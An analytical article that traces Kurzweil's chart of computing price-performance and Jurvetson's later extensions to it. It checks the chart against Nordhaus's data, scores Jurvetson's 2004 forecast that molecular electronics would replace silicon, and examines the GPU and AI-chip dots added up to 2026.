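# Steve Jurvetson's extension of Kurzweil's chart of computing power per dollar

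## Kurzweil's chart before Jurvetson extended it, 1999 to 2005

Steve Jurvetson, an American venture capitalist, has shown audiences a chart of computing power per dollar for more than twenty years. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil published the original in 1999 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Jurvetson has since added newer machines to it and used it to forecast that progress would outlast the silicon transistor.

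The chart shows the price-performance of computing from about 1900 onwards. Each dot is one machine, plotted by year against the calculations per second that $1,000 of its hardware could perform. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described the dots as 49 famous calculators and computers. Jurvetson describes each one as a frontier point, the machine with the best price-performance of its day. The two descriptions don't quite match, since a famous machine didn't necessarily have the best price-performance.

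Placing a dot on the chart requires a machine's speed, its price and an index of inflation. ENIAC, an electronic computer that the US Army paid for, began work in 1946. It could do about 5,000 additions a second and cost a little under $490,000. American consumer prices rose by a factor of roughly 8.5 between 1946 and 1999, so ENIAC cost about $4.2 million in constant 1999 dollars. Dividing 5,000 by the price in thousands of dollars, 4,200, puts the dot at about 1.2 calculations per second per $1,000. The result depends on what counts as a calculation. ENIAC could do fewer than 400 multiplications a second, and counting those instead would lower the dot by more than a factor of ten.

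That error would look small on the page because the chart is semi-log, so each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains that a straight line on such an axis means a constant growth rate. A line that bends upwards means that growth is speeding up. The scale makes a century of progress legible, but it also makes large errors look small. Kurzweil's curve climbs by more than fourteen factors of ten over the twentieth century, so a tenfold mistake about one machine moves its dot by about 7 percent of the curve's height.

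### Why this is not Moore's law

Kurzweil's chart shows computing power per dollar, though people often call it a picture of Moore's law, which is about the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, found that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year. He extrapolated the trend for a decade, to 65,000 components by 1975, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the forecast. Moore (1975) plotted the component counts of complex chips again in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, and that year he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The popular figure of 18 months comes from his Intel colleague David House, who was talking about the speed of chips.

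None of these figures measures how much computing power a dollar buys. Kurzweil preferred speed per unit of cost because it also reflects improvements in computer design, such as parallel processing and caching, which a count of components misses. He added that smaller circuits run faster because electrons travel a shorter distance. By his account, doubling the transistors every 24 months therefore quadrupled computing power, which is a doubling every year.

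Mixing up the two rates greatly changes a forecast. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 32 after ten years and 1,024 after twenty. The 18-month version gives about a hundredfold increase per decade.

### Five technologies, and a curve that bends upwards

The integrated circuit dates from around 1958, more than halfway along the chart, so many of the dots belong to older technologies. Kurzweil (2002), in *Accelerating Intelligence*, listed five technologies in order: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. His examples run from the punched-card equipment of the 1890 census to the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. Moore's law covers only the integrated circuit, which Kurzweil took as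 a reason to expect the larger trend to continue after Moore's law ended.

Kurzweil's explanation is that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near some limit. The vacuum tube is his clearest example. He recounted in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that engineers shrank tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then the transistor, a different kind of device, took over. If a new S-curve starts climbing about when the old one flattens, the combined line can keep rising exponentially. Jurvetson made the same argument in 2004. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow, with carbon nanotubes as his favourite candidate.

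The S-curve argument explains why no single technology could have sustained the trend for a century, but it does much less to explain why a successor should arrive on time. For that, Kurzweil relied on four past transitions and on the number of candidate technologies, at least twenty by his count. He conceded that nobody can reliably predict which candidate will succeed. The four transitions are some evidence that a fifth will follow, but confidence in it requires more than a list of candidates.

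Kurzweil's plot of 49 machines curved instead of forming a straight line. He found that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He called this a double exponential, meaning growth whose doubling time shrinks.

The appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, derives a double exponential curve. In his model, V is computing power per unit cost and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Then dW/dt is a constant times W, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Next he adds N, the resources that the world devotes to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially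 too. Now dW/dt is proportional to N times W, and the exponent itself grows exponentially. The double exponential depends on this growth in N. If spending on computation levels off, N becomes a constant and the model gives an ordinary exponential again. The formula he derived in 2001 had an exponent that grew only with the square of time, which bends upwards but is not a double exponential.

For the data themselves Kurzweil fitted this curve, where S is calculations per second per $1,000:

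S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives 10^−5 calculations per second per $1,000 for 1900, or one calculation in a little over a day, and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. For 1946 it gives 0.34, so the ENIAC dot worked out above would be about three and a half times the curve's value, which is close for this chart.

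### The date for a human brain

Kurzweil then projected the curve forward to the point where $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain. In the 2001 essay, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He put the date at around 2023. In the 2005 appendix, he halved the requirement to 10^16, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and kept the year 2023.

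By 2023 the fitted curve doubles in about eleven months, so halving the target moves the date by less than a year. Because the curve is so steep, even much bigger errors about the brain have a limited effect on the forecast. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also gives a figure of 10^19 for simulating the details of every neuron and connection, and on the fitted curve that thousandfold increase delays the date by only eight or nine years.

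Kurzweil was not consistent about the date, though. In the 2001 essay he also predicted that personal computers would match the brain "by around 2020", and he repeated this, with the higher figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). In a timeline in Computerwoche, a German computing newspaper, he predicted 10^16 for $1,000 in 2020. His forecast can therefore fairly be stated as 1 to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second between 2020 and 2023.

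For the years from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil assumed that the calculations would be the kind that neural networks need, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional processor's. He estimated that this switch was worth about six years of progress. The projected part of the curve therefore uses a slightly different unit from the historical part, and anyone who checks the forecast has to decide which kind of calculation to use. Kurzweil also made clear that the forecast covered only hardware. Matching the brain's capacity was necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, which would also require the right software.

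### Depression, war and Nordhaus's break

Jurvetson also concludes from the chart that the Great Depression, the world wars and the various recessions made no meaningful difference to its course, and that the pace of innovation therefore does not depend on the economy. Kurzweil makes a slightly different point in the 2005 appendix, where he treats the Depression as a weak cycle on top of the economy's own exponential growth, which afterwards returned to its old path.

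The best check on Jurvetson's version is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), by an economist at Yale. Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from arithmetic by hand to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of manual calculation to one and linked several measures of performance into a single index, starting with the time a machine took to add and ending with modern suites of test programs. His costs include capital and operating expenses, while Kurzweil's chart uses the price of the hardware. To test the index, a colleague timed a Dell computer on simple additions and multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation by this test, and 410 billion times as powerful by the index.

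The table gives his growth rates for the cost of a unit of computing power in constant dollars. The rates are logarithmic, so a decline of 45 percent a year means the cost halves in about a year and a half. The last column gives the halving time for each rate.

| Period | Change in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | −0.6% | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | −45.1% | 1.5 years |
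| 1955–1965 | −42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | −36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | −21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | −74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | −60.8% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus finds a sharp break in the trend. His statistical test puts it in 1944, though the data cannot separate that year from its neighbours. The rate before 1945 is so close to zero that it could be zero, so on these figures there was hardly any trend for the Depression to interrupt. The war coincides with the point at which costs began to fall fast, which makes the figures poor evidence that wars make no difference. Nordhaus notes that the main elements of the computer revolution, including relays, vacuum tubes and the stored program, came together around that time, and ENIAC was an army project.

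Jurvetson's claim does better after 1945. Costs fell quickly in every period, whatever the economy was doing. But the fall was not steady, and it did not accelerate in the orderly way that Kurzweil's three doubling times suggest: the halving time lengthened for three decades and then dropped by more than two thirds. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. (He also credits Moore with the 18-month forecast, a slip that doesn't touch his own data.)

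The economist Arnold Kling reports a more general objection from the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who argues that improvements in computing should not be treated as arriving from outside the economy. Kurzweil's model is closer to Tuomi's view than to Jurvetson's on this point, because in that model the acceleration comes from rising spending on computation.

One reply in Kurzweil's defense is that the flat stretch before the war rests on Nordhaus's weakest data. Nordhaus gathered performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for early machines differed by as much as a factor of three, and he describes all the data from before 1945 as subject to large errors.

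The roboticist Moravec (1998) plotted 150 machines in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* and found that calculators had become a thousand times faster than manual methods between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus puts the gain from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps a factor of ten. Errors of a factor of three cannot explain that difference, so the choice of machines and tasks probably matters as well. Moravec's chart is not independent support for Kurzweil's, because the source list for *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the chart in the 2005 book, includes Moravec's data. Moravec too found that growth sped up with the electronic computers of the war.

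Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), a group led from the Santa Fe Institute, found better support. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, they studied long series for six measures of information technology, including calculations per second and their cost. They kept only the record-setting machines, which is closer to Jurvetson's idea of a frontier than Nordhaus's broader sample is. They could reject a plain exponential in all six series, and doubling times shrank. They then compared a smoothly accelerating curve with two exponentials joined at a break, but could not determine from the data which fit better. Kurzweil's double exponential came third, in what they call a very close race.

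Nagy and colleagues also declined to interpret their fitted breakpoints as technological revolutions, and they cited Jurvetson's 2009 warning that whoever chooses the segments of a curve can tell almost any story with them. The warning is a reasonable objection to treating 1944 as the year when everything changed, and smooth acceleration remains a possible reading of the record. It is a weaker defence of the claim about war and depression, because Nagy and colleagues compared the shapes of curves and did not test what caused them.

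## Jurvetson's forecast of computing beyond silicon, 2003 to 2005

Jurvetson's claim that wars and recessions did not affect the curve was part of a larger argument about what would happen when silicon transistors stopped improving. He expected devices built from molecules to replace them and the curve to continue. He made the case most fully in a March 2004 paper, and that September he added a date to the forecast.

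He was also a regular at Accelerating Change, a yearly Stanford conference on the quickening pace of technology. The evidence for what he did there is mostly announcements and programmes. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating-change conference announced* (2003) lists him among that September's speakers, and a press release from the host, the Institute for Accelerating Change (2003), gives his subject as how investors should allow for acceleration when deciding what to fund. In 2004 Accelerating Change billed him as moderator of a debate on transparency and surveillance. In 2005 the organisers' newsletter (ASF, 2005) announced him with the title "Open Genes, Memes, & Dreams", and the Accelerating Change programme also listed him on the closing panel.

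*Accelerating Change* (2005), one attendee's notes from that year, leaves out Jurvetson's talk but reports that another speaker, the technology writer George Gilder, described Kurzweil's charts as experience curves. These relate the cost of a product to the total number that manufacturers have ever made. If Gilder was right, progress depends on how much the industry produces, and therefore on the economy. A recession might still be hard to see on the chart, since a year or two of weak sales makes little difference to a total that has grown exponentially for decades.

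Jurvetson made his case to chip designers in *Nanotech and the Future of Moore's Law*, a keynote at their 2004 Hot Chips conference. According to a CNET report quoted in Foresight Institute's *Jurvetson sees nanotechnology innovation wave*, he predicted a wave of innovation from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, even though Nanosys, a prominent company in the field, had just cancelled its plans to go public. One of his examples was a protein from hot springs that can leave behind an array of tiny metal posts. Chipmakers might conceivably use these posts, but he acknowledged that any commercial use was remote.

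### Why the curve would have to leave silicon

Jurvetson (2004) begins *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics and Nanotechnology* by arguing that people who buy chips want computing speed and storage, and that only chipmakers care how many transistors supply them. By that measure, the trend had already survived what he counted as five changes of technology, though Kurzweil's chart has only four.

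Jurvetson said that the computing power $1,000 buys doubled every two years over the century as a whole, and every year in the 30 years up to 2004. He repeated both figures in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). The one-year doubling time looks too short. Nordhaus's rates give about 22 doublings between 1974 and 2004 instead of 30, which makes the total growth about 200 times smaller.

Jurvetson also added one dot of his own, in green in the upper right corner, for the cheapest PC on Walmart's website, to make sure that the trend had continued. The cheapest PC doesn't necessarily offer the most computation per dollar, so it may not have been a frontier point by his own definition. That makes it a slightly harder test for the curve, though it was still only one machine.

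Jurvetson next argued that CMOS was running into physical limits. A CMOS transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one electrode, the gate, turns the current through a channel of silicon on or off. A thin insulating layer of oxide separates the gate from the channel. By 2004 Intel had thinned this layer to 1.2 nanometres, and Jurvetson expected it to be three atoms thick in the generation due in 2007. Electrons can cross such a thin barrier by quantum tunnelling. Once the current leaking through the gate rivals the current in the channel, the gate no longer controls the switch.

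Heat was another problem, and start-ups were already working on ways to remove 100 watts from each square centimetre of chip. Money was also a problem, because a new chip factory cost $3 billion and the price was doubling every three years. Jurvetson added that Moore now expected CMOS to reach its limits in 2017.

These were real problems, but the paper was too quick to treat them as reasons to abandon silicon. It mentions Intel's solution to the leaking oxide, a different insulator that can be thicker without weakening control of the channel. Intel began selling chips with this insulator in 2007, and their channels were still silicon. The trend in factory costs didn't hold either. If it had, a factory would cost nearly $500 billion in 2026, far more than any does.

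### Molecular electronics, starting with memory

Jurvetson's main candidate to succeed CMOS was molecular electronics, which uses single molecules or small groups of them as switches and memory cells. His first reason was their size, as he estimated that a drop of water contains about 100 times as many molecules as all the transistors ever built. In 2002, IBM researchers had arranged carbon monoxide molecules on copper to make a sorting circuit 260,000 times smaller than its equivalent from a modern chip factory.

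Jurvetson thought chips would have to change mainly because of power. He wrote that chipmakers couldn't pile transistors into a solid block because the silicon would melt. The brain is a solid block of circuitry, and he put its efficiency per calculation at 100 million times that of the best processors. That is evidence that physics allows such efficiency, but not that anyone could manufacture it or that the molecules he had in mind were the way to achieve it.

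He also expected molecular chips to be cheap. Chemists would build the complexity into the molecules, which would then arrange themselves on a wafer at about room temperature, so no machine would have to place each one. Some designs would also keep their data without power.

Jurvetson thought memory would come first because it is the easiest part of a computer to replace. A memory chip is a regular grid of identical cells. The manufacturer can sell a new one without redesigning anything else if it responds to the same signals as ordinary DRAM, the main memory of a computer. Processors are much harder to replace because they depend on complicated wiring, and a three-dimensional processor might need a new kind of computer and new software. He therefore put flat memory chips in the medium term and three-dimensional electronics in the long term.

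Jurvetson's main example was ZettaCore, a Denver company. It stored data in porphyrins, molecules similar to chlorophyll, by adding or removing electrons. A molecule could hold up to eight distinct states, enough for three bits. The factory would make a nearly standard silicon memory chip and apply the molecules last, so that the chemistry couldn't disturb earlier steps. According to Jurvetson, ZettaCore had a working megabit chip and had tested its technology through a trillion read-write cycles.

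This was a sensible way to start a business but an odd first step towards replacing CMOS. Ordinary silicon circuits still selected and read the molecular cells, so every chip ZettaCore sold would have needed CMOS.

When a reader of his blog suggested superconducting circuits as the successor to silicon, Jurvetson replied that they would require too many changes inside the factory, and pointed out how long chipmakers had taken to adopt something as simple as copper wiring. The same objection applies to molecular processors, but not to molecular memory, because the memory doesn't require changes to the rest of the chip.

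### The 25-year forecast, as of late 2026

In September 2004 Jurvetson wrote on his blog that CMOS transistors on silicon would be "as obsolete as the vacuum tube" within 25 years, or by September 2029. Readers objected that guitarists still like vacuum tubes. He answered that CMOS would keep some uses too, but would no longer be the mainstream or the majority. This makes the forecast easy to score by checking whether most chips still use silicon CMOS.

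Chips still use silicon transistors, and with less than three years left the forecast will almost certainly fail. Chipmakers have instead changed the transistor's shape. From about 2012 they turned the flat channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides, and from 2022 they began wrapping the gate all the way around thin sheets of silicon. Both changes address the problem Jurvetson had described by giving the gate more control over the channel.

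Even a new form of silicon transistor takes years to reach the market. IBM presented a 2-nanometre chip in 2021 (the figure is the generation's name and doesn't measure any part of the transistor). Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that works with IBM, hopes to mass-produce chips of that generation in 2027. Shilov (2026) reports in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company has made working gate-all-around transistors but is having trouble combining them into SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, and that the 2027 date is at risk. A successor to CMOS would already have to be in mass production to have any real chance of winning most of the market by 2029.

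The next generation of chips won't make the forecast come true. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, describes an IBM chip with nearly 100 billion transistors on an area the size of a fingernail. IBM stacks the transistors vertically and expects that the chip could reach the market within about five years, which may be after Jurvetson's deadline. He had expected molecules to make chips three-dimensional, but IBM is starting to do it with transistors. If his water-drop comparison was right, about 170 million of these chips would contain as many transistors as the world had made by 2004.

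Jurvetson was partly right about silicon's limits, though. IBM's new chip has nearly twice the transistor density of its 2021 chip. At Moore's pace of a doubling every two years, density would have grown almost sixfold in that time. Two laboratory chips from one company are weak evidence about a whole industry, but they suggest that progress in silicon slowed without anything replacing it. The 2004 paper's secondary prediction, that power per calculation would matter more than clock speed, has also held up. IBM advertises its new chip as up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the last.

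Memory, where Jurvetson expected the change to begin, is still mostly silicon too. Downing (2026), in *Gelsinger-backed Nagare Labs' capacitorless Z2RAM promises SRAM speed with DRAM density*, covers a start-up whose best published cell holds data for more than 300 seconds at 85°C, though other figures are projections. The title suggests that SRAM and DRAM remain the standard for new memory technologies to beat. Amir (2026), in *Key partner to Nvidia, ASML and TSMC brings next-gen RAM and NAND*, reports on replacements for DRAM and flash memory at the research centre imec. These are also still in the laboratory.

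A reader of Jurvetson's September 2004 post *Accelerating Change and Societal Shock* objected that new technology can spread only as fast as people build the infrastructure it needs. Jurvetson agreed that adoption moves more slowly than invention and slows it, which was part of the difficulty with his forecast for CMOS. The forecast required somebody to invent a better device and the industry then to replace nearly everything it made, all within 25 years.

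### What became of the companies

Jurvetson had a financial stake in this forecast. He said in *Why you should care about nanotech* that about 30 percent of the investments of his firm, Draper Fisher Jurvetson (DFJ), were in the broad area of nanotechnology. The 2004 paper names five companies that DFJ had backed to extend Moore's law beyond 2017: Nantero, ZettaCore, Coatue, D-Wave and FlexICs. None of them produced a successor to CMOS.

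Nantero came closest to a product. It made memory from carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon about ten atoms wide. In the early design, a voltage bent a tube towards an electrode, and the weak attraction between molecules then held it there without power. In 2002 the company promised to reach the market within two years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *With $31.5 Million in New Funds, Nantero Keeps Up the Good Fight*. In 2008 it sold its government business to Lockheed Martin.

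A licensing deal with the Japanese chipmaker Fujitsu revived Nantero's prospects. IEEE Spectrum's *Carbon Nanotube Memory Company's Ship May Finally Come In* explains that Fujitsu wanted nanotube memory for large capacities because its own ferroelectric memory was hard to shrink. Electronic Design later reported that Fujitsu planned to introduce the chips the following year. They were due in 2019 but hadn't arrived by 2022, when Nantero's new chief executive, Rob Snowberger, gave the interview in StatNano's *Leading a Carbon Nanotube Innovator Out of the Valley of Death*. The company, which new owners had bought in August 2021, was not profitable.

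Snowberger's explanation was that making one nanotube cell work is much easier than making nearly all of them work. Nantero had produced working chips for many years, and some of its memory flew on a space shuttle in 2009. But an attempt to replace DRAM ended when the cells were reliable only to two sigma, which in the usual statistical sense means that a few bits in every hundred fall outside the limits. The company had since reached five sigma, or less than one in a million. Even that means hundreds of bad bits in a billion-bit chip, and Snowberger said a commercial memory company needs six sigma. DRAM had a lead of several decades in this kind of refinement. At the end of 2023, the slides of *Carbon Nanotube Memory Device (NRAM)* (2023) still presented Nantero's product as a future replacement for DRAM.

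ZettaCore, which Jurvetson had called the leader in commercialising molecular electronics, moved towards selling materials. siliconindia's *ZettaCore* describes it as a developer of molecular materials for current and future chips, with $21 million in new funding and its memory still in development. AMD had already bought Coatue by the time of the 2004 paper, but Coatue's molecular memory never displaced DRAM. FlexICs instead put conventional transistors on plastic to make them cheaper, but it never became a significant supplier.

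D-Wave survived as a maker of quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain kinds of problem. In 2004 the company projected that by 2008 its thumbnail-sized chips would outdo all the computers ever built at simulating nanoscale systems. Jurvetson called the projection jaw-dropping, but it hadn't come true by 2008. D-Wave later won Google, NASA and Lockheed Martin as customers, according to O'Reilly's *Steve Jurvetson*. Jurvetson never expected quantum computers to replace cheap everyday computing in the near term, so D-Wave's survival is weak evidence for his forecast about CMOS.

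Jurvetson wrote that many of the start-ups would become extinct, though a venture capitalist can do well even if four out of five investments fail. He also thought that nobody could foresee the most important developments in nanotechnology. That is a good reason to hold a varied portfolio, but it fits poorly with naming the technology that would replace silicon.

### Two forecasts in one

The 2004 paper forecast that the curve would continue and that a new material would sustain it. The second forecast failed, but the first could still be right, because price-performance can keep rising on silicon if engineers find better ways to use the transistors they have. If that happened, Jurvetson was right about the curve for a reason he hadn't given. Jurvetson inferred from the S-curve argument that a successor must arrive when progress in CMOS flattened, but neither he nor Moore could tell how long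 CMOS would last.

Jurvetson still held the second forecast in 2007, when he described molecular electronics and quantum computing as ways to continue Moore's law, according to Foresight Institute's *Jurvetson podcast on nanotechnology AI*. In *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, Jurvetson (2009) told a Stanford audience only that computing "doesn't have to be CMOS silicon" and that something new "may take over". This version is much easier to defend because it has no deadline and doesn't specify what will replace silicon.

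## How Jurvetson added GPUs and AI chips to the chart, 2009 to 2026

In 2009, the year of that Stanford talk, Jurvetson posted an updated version of the chart on Flickr with Kurzweil's permission and called it "the most important chart in technology business". In a 2015 article for the Computer History Museum, he called it "the most important graph ever conceived". He has since replaced the picture in the Flickr post with one that runs to 2016, so the post no longer shows the 2009 version.

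In December 2016, Jurvetson reported in *Moore's Law over 120 Years* that the seven newest points were all NVIDIA GPUs. General-purpose processors (CPUs) like Intel's had dominated the previous 30 years of the chart.

His worked example was NVIDIA's Titan X graphics card, which did 11 trillion calculations a second and cost $1,200. That comes to about 9 × 10^12 per $1,000, which he rounded to 10^13 and called "perfectly on the line". The curve Kurzweil fitted in 2005 gives about 6.5 × 10^13 for 2016, or seven times as much. Converting the price to 1999 dollars narrows the gap to a factor of five. At the curve's 2016 growth rate, the card was therefore two to three years behind, but the chart spans so many orders of magnitude that the dot still appears to touch the line.

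The $1,200 price also covered only the card, which needs a computer to run it, whereas ENIAC and the Walmart PC were complete machines. Adding a $1,000 computer would nearly halve the card's computing power per dollar. But Jurvetson wrote that his son could get up to 44 trillion simpler integer calculations a second from NVIDIA's latest card, and counting those instead could raise the dot by a factor of four.

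The 2016 chart also had a drawing error. A reader noticed that a dot from 2008 on Kurzweil's chart appeared at about 2004 on Jurvetson's. Jurvetson first replied that the historical points lined up. When the reader sent a comparison, Jurvetson found that the chart's parts had scaled unequally when he enlarged it to fill a slide. The underlying data were correct, and he redrew the chart. A four-year shift on a curve that doubles annually makes a machine look 16 times better for its date.

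### Why GPUs and then ASICs overtook CPUs

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the products. Most of these multiplications don't depend on one another, so thousands can run at once. A CPU is poorly suited to this because it has only a small number of powerful cores. Much of each core's area is used to predict the next instruction and keep data close by, so that a single chain of instructions finishes quickly.

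GPU designers used more of the chip's area for arithmetic. One instruction drives many simple units, each working on different numbers, which suits graphics because the same steps apply to every pixel. Jurvetson had seen the benefit about ten years before his 2016 update. Paul Rhodes, the chief executive of Evolved Machines, recalled that the company's neuron simulations ran 80 times faster after his team moved them to an early NVIDIA card.

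An ASIC for neural networks is even more specialised than a GPU. Its designers can leave out the graphics hardware and arrange the multipliers so that the chip uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer architect John Hennessy (2026) says specialised chips won because they do more arithmetic per memory access and need less control circuitry. Jurvetson gives a similar explanation for GPUs and also likes their resemblance to the brain's sensory cortex.

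The advantage applies only to work that divides up in this way. A GPU would be a poor replacement for the CPU in an office computer, and a TPU couldn't do the job at all. From about 2016, the top of the chart therefore shows the cheapest calculations for neural networks, while the earlier CPU dots show the cheapest calculations for almost any program. Kurzweil assumed a switch of this kind in his projection, but Jurvetson presents the whole chart as a single measure.

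### Tesla, Google and Mythic, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the day after Tesla introduced its D1 chip, Jurvetson added it to the chart and wrote that Tesla "now holds the mantle of Moore's Law". The D1 was an ASIC for Dojo, a supercomputer that Tesla was building to train neural networks and later cancelled. Tesla didn't sell the chip, so it had no market price, and Jurvetson didn't say in his post what cost he used. If he plotted the D1 at what it cost to make, it would look several times better than an identical chip plotted at NVIDIA's selling price, which includes NVIDIA's profit.

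Jurvetson had left out Google's TPUs because Google had not published their cost or enough about their speed. After several people complained on Twitter, he added an estimate for the TPU v4. Google described that chip as about twice as fast as the v3, whose speed was itself an estimate, and he settled on 180 trillion operations a second, half the D1's speed. In January 2022 he wrote that he had obtained the real numbers from Google, that he had overestimated performance per dollar "by a bit", and that he would lower the dot once the numbers were public. Google later published a peak speed of 275 trillion operations a second for the v4. His speed estimate was too low, so he had presumably underestimated the cost.

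The dates needed judgement too. The chart's first dot is the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage began designing in 1837 and nobody completed. It appears at about 1900. Jurvetson said this was because construction took place between 1890 and 1910, and that he had likewise placed Dojo at 2022 rather than at its announcement. The rule is consistent, but an unfinished machine has no purchase price or measured speed. Moving the dot to 1837 would add more than 60 years of very slow progress to the start of the chart.

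The 2021 version also included a plug-in card from the start-up Mythic, whose chip does part of the calculation with analog circuits. Each weight in a neural network is a number that multiplies an input, and the chip stores it as electric charge in a flash memory cell. The input arrives as a voltage, and the current through the cell represents the input times the weight. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a digital number. The chip saves energy because it doesn't fetch the weights from a separate memory.

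Jurvetson said in 2025 that Mythic's first chip started shipping in 2019, but the trade press suggests a later date. Hackster's *Mythic Starts Sampling an "Analog Computing" Deep Learning Accelerator* covered the company's first product at its debut, when only selected customers could get samples. EnterpriseAI's *Mythic AI Targets the Edge AI Market* (2021) dated that debut to about November 2020 and reported that Mythic was still not shipping either of its two chips in June 2021. Jurvetson plotted Mythic's card two months later.

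Mythic claimed a tenfold price advantage over digital chips, but its product page gives no price. Mythic lists the M1, the chip now on sale, at 25 trillion operations a second on three to four watts. At that speed, the M1 would need to cost $250 to reach 10^14 operations a second per $1,000, or $25 to reach 10^15.

In April 2023 Jurvetson added NVIDIA's A100 and H100, the main chips companies then used to train AI models, and coloured the dots by type of chip. He described the H100 as halfway between a GPU and an ASIC because NVIDIA had optimised it for the 8-bit calculations that AI models use. Both chips at least had market prices, though these varied between buyers.

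### Chips that had not shipped, 2024 to 2026

The top right dot in the December 2024 version represented a chip that didn't exist yet. Jurvetson labelled it as a prediction for 2026, showing what Mythic would gain from a "simple process shrink", which means moving the same design from its old 40-nanometre process to one with smaller features. He said the chart covered 128 years, which fits a span from about 1898 to 2026 and would include two years that hadn't happened yet.

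Jurvetson presented the latest known version at a Foresight Institute conference in December 2025 (Jurvetson 2026, *Moonshots @ Vision Weekend USA 2025*). It included Google's TPU v7, which was already in use, and Tesla's AI5 and Mythic's M2, which he said were not yet shipping. He expected the M2 in 2026. His blog's list of posts on AI shows no newer version up to late April 2026.

Neither chip has shipped in 2026. Jurvetson had described AI5 as in final tape-out, when designers send a finished design to the factory. Tesla is using two manufacturers, Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* that Samsung's version reached tape-out only in July 2026. Shilov (2026) reported in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* that this was several months after TSMC's version.

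According to Hu (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, Tesla said on its October earnings call that its Optimus robot would get AI5 around April 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*, reports a mid-2027 target for volume production and cites a Taiwanese report that scarce factory capacity could delay large-scale use in cars until 2028. Tesla says AI5 has about ten times the computing power of AI4, its current chip. It has not published a price and makes the chip for its own products, so AI5 may never have a market price.

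Mythic's chip is also late. Mythic's *Changing the world, not the planet* calls it the "2027 Vanguard M2", and Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* also lists it for 2027 but gives no price. As recently as March 2026, Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* announced that Mythic had chosen Microchip's memory cells for its next generation of processors.

The design also differs from the one behind the 2024 prediction. Jurvetson said in the 2025 talk that moving to a modern process would give Mythic another 65-fold advantage. Vanguard's analog part uses a 28-nanometre process. If a cell's area shrinks with the square of the process size, moving from 40 nanometres to 28 only doubles the number of cells in a given area. The rest of the 65-fold gain would have to come from other changes, such as the separate 5-nanometre digital chip that Mythic has added.

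That digital chip is there because the analog part can only multiply matrices. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication is 95 percent of the problem. If the other 5 percent of the running time stayed the same, even an infinitely fast analog chip would speed up the whole task only twentyfold. In 2021, Ross Pantone, a reader who had followed Mythic since 2017, thought the converters between analog and digital signals would limit the size of the networks that such chips could run, because the converters are large and use a lot of power. Vanguard has 4,096 converters for 30 million cells.

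### A thousandfold jump in four years

Jurvetson's figure for the total improvement across the chart has grown much faster than his trend. The last column of this table shows what his 2021 total would be if it doubled every year.

| Version | Total improvement, by his figures | 2021 total, doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 10^19 | 10^19 |
| April 2023 | 10^19 | 3 × 10^19 |
| December 2024 | 10^21 | 10^20 |
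| December 2025 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^20 |

Rounding explains some of the difference, since he gave only powers of ten. But even with the largest possible rounding errors at both ends, the 2025 total would still be about five times what doubling every year would give.

Mythic's unreleased chip probably explains most of the excess. A 65-fold gain would account for nearly all of the hundredfold jump between 2023 and 2024 if Mythic's older chip was already near the top of the chart. For 2025, Jurvetson said Mythic's chips led by tenfold or more. If that lead belongs to the M2, removing that chip would bring the total down to 10^21 or less. His posts don't list the values of the dots, so the chip's share can't be worked out more exactly.

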